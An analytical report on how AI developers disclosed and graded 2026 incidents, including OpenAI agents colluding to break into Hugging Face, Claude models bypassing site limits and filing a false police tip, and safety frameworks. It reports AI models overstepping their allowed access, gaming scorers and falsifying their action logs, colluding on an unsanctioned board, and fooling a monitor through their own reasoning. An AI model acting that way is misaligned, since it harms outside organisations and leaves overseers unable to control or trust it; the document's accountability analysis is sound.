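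An automated auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such impossible tasks come up in real use, so these rates shouldn't be treated as forecasts. A more serious problem is that in every run in which a model did severe harm, it had correctly stated that at least part of the simulated situation was fake. In a third scenario, which copied parts of the Hugging Face attack, none of the released models carried out the attack, while a model that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

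### What kept the September grade down

"Taken together, our assessment is that these incidents are serious," Anthropic wrote, but it qualified that grade. It pointed out that each model had worked alone, stuck to its exercise and hidden nothing. It also argued that this was not a new kind of misalignment, since its system cards had already described milder cases of both faults. It thought the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and it expected its product safeguards to catch the behaviour if it did occur.

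Anthropic tested that last claim on the first three incidents. The filters that screen its released models for cyberattacks would have blocked all three. A separate filter, which checks the actions of Claude's coding agent, would have blocked two. A third system, which reviews transcripts afterward, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when that reasoning was included and about 50% when researchers removed it. Anthropic's reviewers had made much the same mistake in July, but the monitor's is more serious in practice because a company relies on monitors to find incidents that nobody knows about yet.

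The assurance about concealment also needs a qualification. When researchers interrupted replays to ask Mythos 5 about possible harm, it admitted some in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they told it that its operators would not read the reply. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people. The effect is small and the setting was artificial, and Anthropic found no attempt to destroy or hide evidence in the incidents themselves.

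### October's minor cases

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, covers four further kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved.

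Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found "had minimal real-world impact" and that it considered them "significantly less severe from an alignment and security perspective" than the incidents it had reported in July and September. This wording is more careful than July's because it separates the harm done from the models' conduct and covers only the cases identified "to date". However, readers have less information to check it against, because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

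Anthropic responded more strongly than the grade would suggest. It cut live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). It also briefed the White House. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems.

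A minor grade and a major response can be consistent if Anthropic was responding to the incidents' signal value, and the October cases had some. Anthropic called most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That is close to its September definition of recklessness. At least one of the tasks involved no attack, which weakens September's assurance about ordinary use. The underlying habit evidently extends beyond cyberattack exercises, though the severe behaviour may still be confined to them.

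### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to make up and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the Philadelphia police use to collect tips. Claude filled in a form on the site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder listed there. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to officers, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story.

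The police objected anyway. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families," their statement began, and it called on technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) that the police also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, also emphasized that the company took months to inform the police.

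That complaint treats two delays as one: the time before Anthropic knew about the tip and the time after. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7. That was 81 days after Claude sent the tip and two days before the company published its report. It is less certain when Anthropic discovered the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites TechCrunch for the claim that this happened more than two months after Claude sent it, so no earlier than about September 18. If so, Anthropic told the police within 19 days of discovering the tip, and most of the delay came before the discovery.

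Anthropic has repeatedly been slow to detect incidents. It found the January incident in August, and it found the earliest of the July cases three months after it happened in April. The gap has been shrinking, but three cases are too few to show a trend.

"Minimal" fairly describes the tip's effect, but Anthropic can take little credit for that, because the tip ended up as spam on the police's side while the company knew nothing about it. A believable tip about a different case might have sent detectives after the wrong person, and Anthropic would have been unable to warn them. The company's grade covered the outcome, but the police also objected to how it came about.

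### Outside checks on the grades

METR's investigation is the most substantial outside check on Anthropic's judgment of the four break-ins. Under terms Anthropic announced on September 9, METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and can interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and any extension needs both sides' consent, so Anthropic has a formal say over how long the investigation lasts, although it wrote that it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

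The access to employees may be more useful than the transcripts. Anthropic has already published much about what the models did, but only its staff can explain how they chose the July grade and whether anyone argued for a harsher one.

AISI has provided a check on the other Mythos 5 incident. It published an independent report alongside Anthropic's assessment of October 23.

### Candour or leniency?

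The September revision can be read as a sign of honesty. Anthropic published strong evidence against its own earlier judgment, explained the error, and released the transcript that worried it most. It had promised in July to update its account if details changed, and did so within six weeks. Officials in the nuclear industry routinely correct provisional ratings, and a company that never revised a grade would deserve less trust.

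By July 30 Anthropic was already discussing a review with METR that would include all the transcripts, so it had reason to expect that someone else would find the mistake. That is a reason not to give Anthropic too much credit for correcting itself, although it had invited METR's review.

The less flattering explanation is that Anthropic tends to judge its own incidents too leniently at first. The rise in the grade alone is weak evidence for this, because an unbiased grader's first grade will also be too mild about half the time. The statements of July, August and September concern the same three incidents, so they count as roughly one revision. Later rises in the grades of several separate incidents would be much stronger evidence.

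The cause of the July error is more informative. Anthropic's reviewers relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. When a model reasons its way to the conclusion that an action is allowed, its transcript makes the action look allowed, so even an honest reviewer who grades from that transcript will tend to be lenient. The problem is likely to recur wherever a model's reasoning is the main evidence about its conduct, and it affects first reports most, because the experiments that can correct it take weeks. Commercial pressure may also encourage leniency, but the July mistake can be explained without it. The two readings are therefore compatible, because Anthropic may have been candid in September about a July judgment that its methods had made too lenient.

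Readers have reason to treat a quick grade of this kind as provisional and probably too low. This is hard because the first explanation tends to persist. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* led its account of the September assessment with Mythos 5's recklessness. But The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, also about that assessment, still offered the July explanation: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

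## How did OpenAI and other developers describe their incidents?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion "unprecedented" on July 21, 2026, the day it admitted that its models were responsible. Its later accounts changed the facts more than its judgment of how serious the incident was. By late August, readers knew that about 700 agents had taken part, that the behaviour behind the attack had started in May, and that OpenAI staff had seen signs of it and let the tests continue.

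### An attack by an unknown AI

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. The company had detected an intruder in its production systems earlier that week and concluded that an autonomous AI system had run the attack from start to finish. The intruder had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

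Hugging Face's AI tools flagged the incident, and its staff then used AI to work through a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial frontier models, but those models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. It suggested that the attacker was either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model with none. The attack actually came from OpenAI's own models, which were running in a test for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. OpenAI didn't know this either when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

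### OpenAI's account in July

Four days later, OpenAI (2026) said it was the source. The title of its post emphasized a partnership with Hugging Face to address a security incident, but the text was blunter. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability, and called this "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Altman called it a "significant security incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

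OpenAI said the models had become "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions. It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, and added that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

Other AI executives wanted more detail. On July 24 an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the incident "marks an important moment for AI safety" and promised a technical report but gave no release date. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions the day before because the investigation was still under way.

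OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post on July 28. One corrected the description of the "pre-release model", an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. Another disclosed that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. At about the same time, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem, in which it counted roughly 17,600 actions by the attacker, most of which failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

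### What the August reports changed

On August 26 OpenAI published a long blog post and a 37-page technical report. The same day, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found each other on an unsanctioned message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

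These figures surprised many people. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted them with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. Hugging Face had described a swarm in its first disclosure, but in July OpenAI did not say how many agents were involved and referred only to "the models" or "the model".

Wijk and colleagues also corrected the account of the agents' motive. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the test's answers. But they thought an automated scorer might disqualify answers they had not earned, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents had misunderstood the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack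 could not have improved any agent's score.

The most important correction concerns who noticed the attack. The July statement that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally was true of an alert on July 19, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and that this activity was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach. Investigators made the connection on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face for a week, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, though readers of the July statement could easily have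 thought that OpenAI had caught it.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the agents. The agents began leaving each other notes in May, and late that month an internal team saw some of the notes and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same hacking test and found the agents' message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal OpenAI service. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

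The advice of June 27 was also a judgment of severity, and probably the most harmful one in the affair. Nobody outside OpenAI saw it at the time, so public relations can't explain it. The staff on call appear to have treated a sign of worse to come as a contained nuisance, which is the error to expect from Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near misses.

OpenAI was not entirely consistent about how much blame it accepted for not responding sooner. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which admits a failure and not just a missed opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was harsher, saying that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

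### How OpenAI's language compares with Anthropic's

OpenAI called its incident "unprecedented," meaning that nothing like it had happened before. An event can be unprecedented without doing much damage or being anyone's fault. OpenAI also linked the word to its models' skill and, in the same post, invited security teams to apply for access to them, so the post was both alarming and a little flattering to the company.

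In its first judgment, nine days later, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failure, and so took a position on whether the models had misbehaved. OpenAI avoided that question in July, when it wrote that the incident showed a need for better alignment, protection during tests and monitoring, so it had less to withdraw later. In August it listed four patterns of misalignment, including cheating for reward and agents adopting goals from one another, and wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". Five days later, Anthropic accepted that its own incidents involved alignment problems.

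OpenAI could also offer less reassurance than Anthropic, which could point out that each copy of Claude had acted alone and hidden nothing. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents had cooperated, and Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries. The falsification was small in scale, and wherever the agents explained it, they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. That makes it less sinister, but investigators also rely on those records.

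Both companies stressed that the safeguards in their released products had been switched off or reduced, and both argued that better safeguards would have caught the problem. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the result may partly reflect hindsight. Human responders had also received the June 27 alert, and they let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This addresses the responders' failure to stop the run more directly than a better monitor does.

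OpenAI's actions fit its stronger language. By late August it had locked away the research model, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### Limits of scope and timing

OpenAI graded the event as severe but wrote in August that it "did not affect OpenAI customer data, product functionality, or availability". This matters to OpenAI's customers, but the main victim was another company, Hugging Face. The agents had run their own commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

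The July update contained a similar assurance, that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. This was accurate, but it did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market in a version with more safeguards. OpenAI later disclosed that a different internal model had joined the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. This model came from the same family as Astra, the company's next release, though its final training was different. The July assurance remained true because it covered only Hugging Face, but it gave readers little information about whether the next product came from a model family involved in an attack.

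OpenAI had used similar language that summer about a milder case, in which an internal model that had disproved a geometry conjecture also behaved in unwanted ways. In a post that thezvi quoted, OpenAI said this happened during "limited, monitored internal use". The Hugging Face tests were also internal and partly monitored.

The delay also made the incident look less serious at first. OpenAI published its full account five weeks after it admitted responsibility, so early coverage relied on an account that left out the May and June warnings. In July, OpenAI also postponed any judgment under its own safety framework until the review was over. Investigators often need weeks, and a hasty technical report might have contained more mistakes like Anthropic's.

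For their independent investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on July 7 to 13. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and the company's own investigation. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they stated that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their work is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but the public still depends mostly on OpenAI for information about what its staff knew and decided.

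### How many incidents were there?

On July 28 OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, and only "a small number of cases" in which models had used accounts on other services. Reuters then reported that OpenAI was investigating further incidents. According to CTech, which relayed the story, an unnamed source called them limited in scope and said that none of the agents were believed to have escaped OpenAI's network. That appears to conflict with OpenAI's statement that models had used accounts on other services, unless the source meant different cases.

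On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents at outside testers. In one, the security firm Irregular ran a test that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but an OpenAI model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI wrote that the model had mistaken the site for part of the simulation. Anthropic later tested the same explanation for its own incidents and withdrew it, but OpenAI reported no comparable test.

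AISI, the British testing body, had found the other incident. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond their permitted scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributed the other 17 to an unnamed lab's models, and AISI's own report that day was about Anthropic's Mythos 5. Without the number of runs each model had, OpenAI's lower count is little evidence that its model behaved better.

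The incident that most damaged OpenAI's reputation did very little harm. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The pages had been deleted, but the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

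OpenAI argued in its defence that the industry had no agreed rule for such cases. The company wrote in a post, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents. The defence has some force, because a dormant wiki full of strange posts is hardly a security breach. But by then OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, and the wiki was further evidence of agents writing to outside sites in ways nobody had intended, whether or not anyone was using it.

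On September 16 OpenAI published its voluntary rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Those reports did not cover every incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

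These totals may not conflict, because there is no standard definition of an incident. OpenAI treats the actions of 700 agents over several days as a single incident. Anthropic grouped six test runs into three incidents. Some of the 80 losses of control may have been trivial. A developer can therefore make its record look better or worse by choosing how to count incidents, without hiding or inventing anything. Counts of the outside systems affected, or of the runs in which a model left its test environment, would be harder to adjust.

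### An earlier revision: the flattering chatbot

OpenAI had followed a first explanation of an incident with a fuller one before. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon noticed that the chatbot praised almost anything they told it, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In its first explanation, on April 29, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback, which had made the answers overly supportive and insincere. It acknowledged that such answers could unsettle and distress users.

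In its second explanation, on May 2, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it now believed this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had warned before the launch that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, so it went ahead, which it now called the wrong decision. It also described the possible harm more seriously than in its first explanation, mentioning mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

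The two cases otherwise have little in common, since GPT-4o did not break into anything and its flattery reached ordinary users directly. But in both, the first account described what the model did, and the later one revealed that people at OpenAI had noticed something wrong and the company had carried on. Readers of any developer's first incident report might reasonably ask who noticed what beforehand, because that information seems to come out late.

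### Meta, Google and xAI

In May 2025 xAI (now SpaceXAI) blamed an "unauthorized modification" of its chatbot Grok's instructions for a series of posts about "white genocide" in South Africa. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The company apologized for "horrific behavior" but blamed an update to surrounding code, which it described as independent of the language model. In its own case, Anthropic also at first placed the cause outside the model, in its test environment.

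In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini image generator from making pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, including racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. Google attributed the fault to how it had tuned the model, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable". Meta confirmed in August 2025 that its internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, but only after Reuters had obtained the rules. Meta called those passages erroneous and removed them.

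None of these statements reveals much about how the three companies' models behave as agents in a hacking test.

### Why silence is not evidence of safety

A developer that reports no incidents may have had none, or it may not have looked for them. Anthropic started searching its records only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have appeared to have a clean record for months longer.

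Developers can also miss incidents that happen on other people's computers. OpenAI learned of the two cases at AISI and Irregular because the testers told it. A developer may also know about an episode and decide it doesn't need reporting, as OpenAI did with the wiki. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that such an episode fits none of the European Union's reporting categories cleanly, and that the EU's reports go to officials rather than the public.

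A simple count of published incidents can be badly misleading. Suppose two labs each have 50 incidents in a year. One searches all its records, finds 45 and publishes them all. The other checks a tenth of its records, finds five and publishes the two it considers serious. The public sees 45 incidents from the first lab and two from the second, although the labs' models behaved equally badly and the first lab is much better placed to fix the problems.

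When a lab publishes details of its incidents, critics can use them against it. Reporters knew about OpenAI's missed warnings because OpenAI had listed them, with dates, in its technical report. When OpenAI released its reporting framework, Fried and Sabin (2026) led their article, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, with the incidents, as most journalists would. California's complaint uses the company's own admission of more than 80 losses of control against it and dismisses its blog posts as "self-serving".

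This gives every developer a reason to search less and publish less. But OpenAI's candour explains only part of the scrutiny it received. Much of the criticism was about what it had left out, including the wiki, and California accuses it of refusing to give details of the incidents it knew about. Partial disclosure may be worst for a developer, because it proves that incidents happen and leads people to look for the rest.

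A fairer comparison would begin with how thoroughly each developer searched for incidents. Anthropic at least published the number of transcripts it had searched. Tests by a body such as AISI are better still if it runs every developer's models under the same conditions and publishes the number of runs, because a developer can't improve its result by not reporting incidents.

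## What do the labs' own safety frameworks count as severe?

Safety frameworks reserve "severe" for disasters, and they mostly grade what a model can do rather than what it has done. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei feared damage of about that size from a swarm of agents taking over the internet, so the framework and the industry's general warnings use roughly the same scale. The Hugging Face break-in and the false tip in Philadelphia are too small to count as severe by this definition. Developers therefore have little guidance from their frameworks on how to describe real incidents, and they choose their own terms.

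### How a safety framework works

OpenAI tracks an ability if it can trace a plausible route from that ability to severe harm and can measure the ability in tests. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three abilities met these criteria in the April 2025 version of its framework, which sets two capability thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

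| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
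| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. The group makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, not just the scores.

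The group then recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group may consult outside experts, who have no vote. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

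OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, safeguards are also required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until the company has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, its rules require it to halt further development.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both tie their safeguards to a model's abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. As a model's abilities grow, it moves to a higher level with stricter safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Each company tests its own models and decides whether they have reached a level.

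### Why an incident usually has no grade

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do if the most dangerous people used it. A very capable model can therefore get the highest danger rating even if it behaves perfectly, while a less capable one may go unrated despite ruining a customer's files.

OpenAI's tests of two of its models show that a model with a higher risk rating can behave better than one with a lower rating. After the Hugging Face breach, researchers built simulated hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Yet Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity and Sol only High. Both ratings may be correct, but they would mislead someone who wants to know which model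 is more likely to cause an incident.

An incident could still lead to a review under the framework, because OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working, though a review doesn't produce a grade. The framework also lists some kinds of bad conduct, such as a model undermining its safeguards, as research areas, but these have no High or Critical threshold.

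OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, comes closer to grading incidents. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as "severe harm", a monetary threshold over a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It also refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for deciding whether an event counts as a safety incident and for "determining severity".

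OpenAI grades incidents under an internal plan, but its framework doesn't give the scale. When OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach "unprecedented" and Altman called it "significant", readers couldn't tell whether either word matched a level in that plan, or whether the people who chose the words had looked at it.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives part of a numbered scale for grading misaligned actions. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as one form of data deletion. OpenAI used the grades in simulations of the model at work. The system card also reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that Astra received about half as many flags for "higher-severity" misalignment as Sol in a simulation of more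 than 54,000 coding tasks.

OpenAI could use such grades for real events. When GPT-5.6 deleted the home folders of users who had given it full access, an OpenAI employee called the deletion an "honest mistake". That may be a fair account of the cause, but it is milder than anything the Level 3 definition would suggest. If OpenAI had published a grade, users could have seen both the employee's explanation and how severe the company judged the incident to be.

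The reporting process that OpenAI announced in September 2026 doesn't grade cases by severity either. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and safety staff then put it on one of three tracks. According to Fried and Sabin, cases ready for disclosure should become public within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases, which often involve other companies, take longer. The tracks depend on how much work remains before publication, so a trivial case and an alarming one could share a track.

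This design makes sense because OpenAI says it prefers to disclose a case even when its significance is uncertain, so staff don't have to agree on how serious it is before the public hears about it. The on-call staff who let the hacking test continue in June had misjudged how serious it was. But the design leaves readers to work out for themselves which cases are worse. In one of the first six reports, agents put a workbook on public file-hosting services although their instructions were to use only local files. In another, a model invented financial data that it had failed to find. Neither case has anything to do with a capability threshold.

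OpenAI may eventually connect incidents to its decisions about training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover investigations of misalignment incidents. If an unexplained incident could delay a training run, its severity would have a practical meaning even without a number. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would codify this.

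Anthropic took another partial step in its August Risk Report, where it at least judged conduct by claiming that known misalignment has a low expected harm. But that claim covers the company's models in general, and Anthropic still had to choose its own words to describe the four break-ins in September.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" rule

The thresholds are open to dispute even when applied to models. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own framework required. A California law that took effect in January requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the alleged lapse may also have been illegal.

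The missing safeguards were meant to protect against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

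The disagreement is about how to read a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The required safeguards for High cybersecurity capability include protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. In the column to the left, which describes the risk, OpenAI warns that a High model "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could undermine the company's ability to track every other danger. OpenAI in effect treated long-range autonomy as a condition for requiring the safeguards.

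This reading is possible, since it makes sense to match each safeguard to the risk beside it. But the Midas Project's reading is more natural, and another passage supports it. Where OpenAI discusses long-range autonomy directly, it proposes in response a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High ability in any tracked area. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote of the supposed ambiguity that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

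Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed to show that the model lacked autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led the world in tests of autonomous work. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had also advertised the new model as able to "take on long-running tasks", although it added that users could steer the model as it worked. A long coding job also differs from an undirected cyberattack.

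OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether the model met it, and then explained what the rule meant in a document released with the product. It may have acted in good faith, but because the clarification came out on the day of the launch, it can't reassure anyone that OpenAI would have delayed the launch if the rule had required it. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

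### Did the Hugging Face models reach "Critical"?

In July, some outside specialists said the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion appeared to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If so, OpenAI should have either put much stronger protections around them during development or stopped developing them.

A model can qualify in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from beginning to end against hardened targets, given only a general goal. ("Hardened" means specially strengthened against attack.)

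The intrusion doesn't establish the first, because a breach of one company and a few accounts elsewhere can't show what the models would do to many critical systems. It matches the second more closely, because the agents chose the target and ran the whole attack themselves.

The words "hardened" and "novel" in the definition are harder to apply, because OpenAI doesn't specify how strong a target's defences must be or how much of an attack must be new. Fried and Sabin noted that many security experts have argued that basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. If that is true of Hugging Face, it was not a hardened target. OpenAI's threshold is also about what "a model" can do, whereas here about 700 agents made thousands of attempts, most of which failed. Many agents can sometimes get in where a single agent would give up, and it's unclear from the definition whether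 that counts as the model's ability.

Before the breach, OpenAI had rated Sol, one of the models involved, as High. The GPT-5.6 system card reported that Sol could find flaws and pieces of attacks but couldn't carry out a complete autonomous attack on a hardened target. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated the High rating on August 7, after the breach. This assessment can be consistent with the intrusion, because Sol was working alongside a more capable research prototype, which may have done the harder parts.

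OpenAI did not give a rating for the prototype in its August and September posts on Critical capabilities. On September 1 it called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, so it had evidently not given the prototype that designation. The framework covers agents for internal use that substantially extend what AI can do, as well as models that could pose a severe risk during development, so the prototype may have needed a rating even if OpenAI never planned to release it. If there was doubt about whether the rules applied, the Safety Advisory Group was responsible for deciding.

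The specialists' claim remains plausible but unproven. The evidence for Astra's rating suggests what standard OpenAI uses in practice. Besides benchmarks, OpenAI described expert tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Those are two kinds of target, so OpenAI either interpreted "many" generously or relied on the second route to a Critical rating. If OpenAI had judged the prototype the same way, it might have rated it Critical. OpenAI could answer most of the question by briefly stating how it rated the prototype, or why it didn't rate it.

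### The missing loss-of-control ratings

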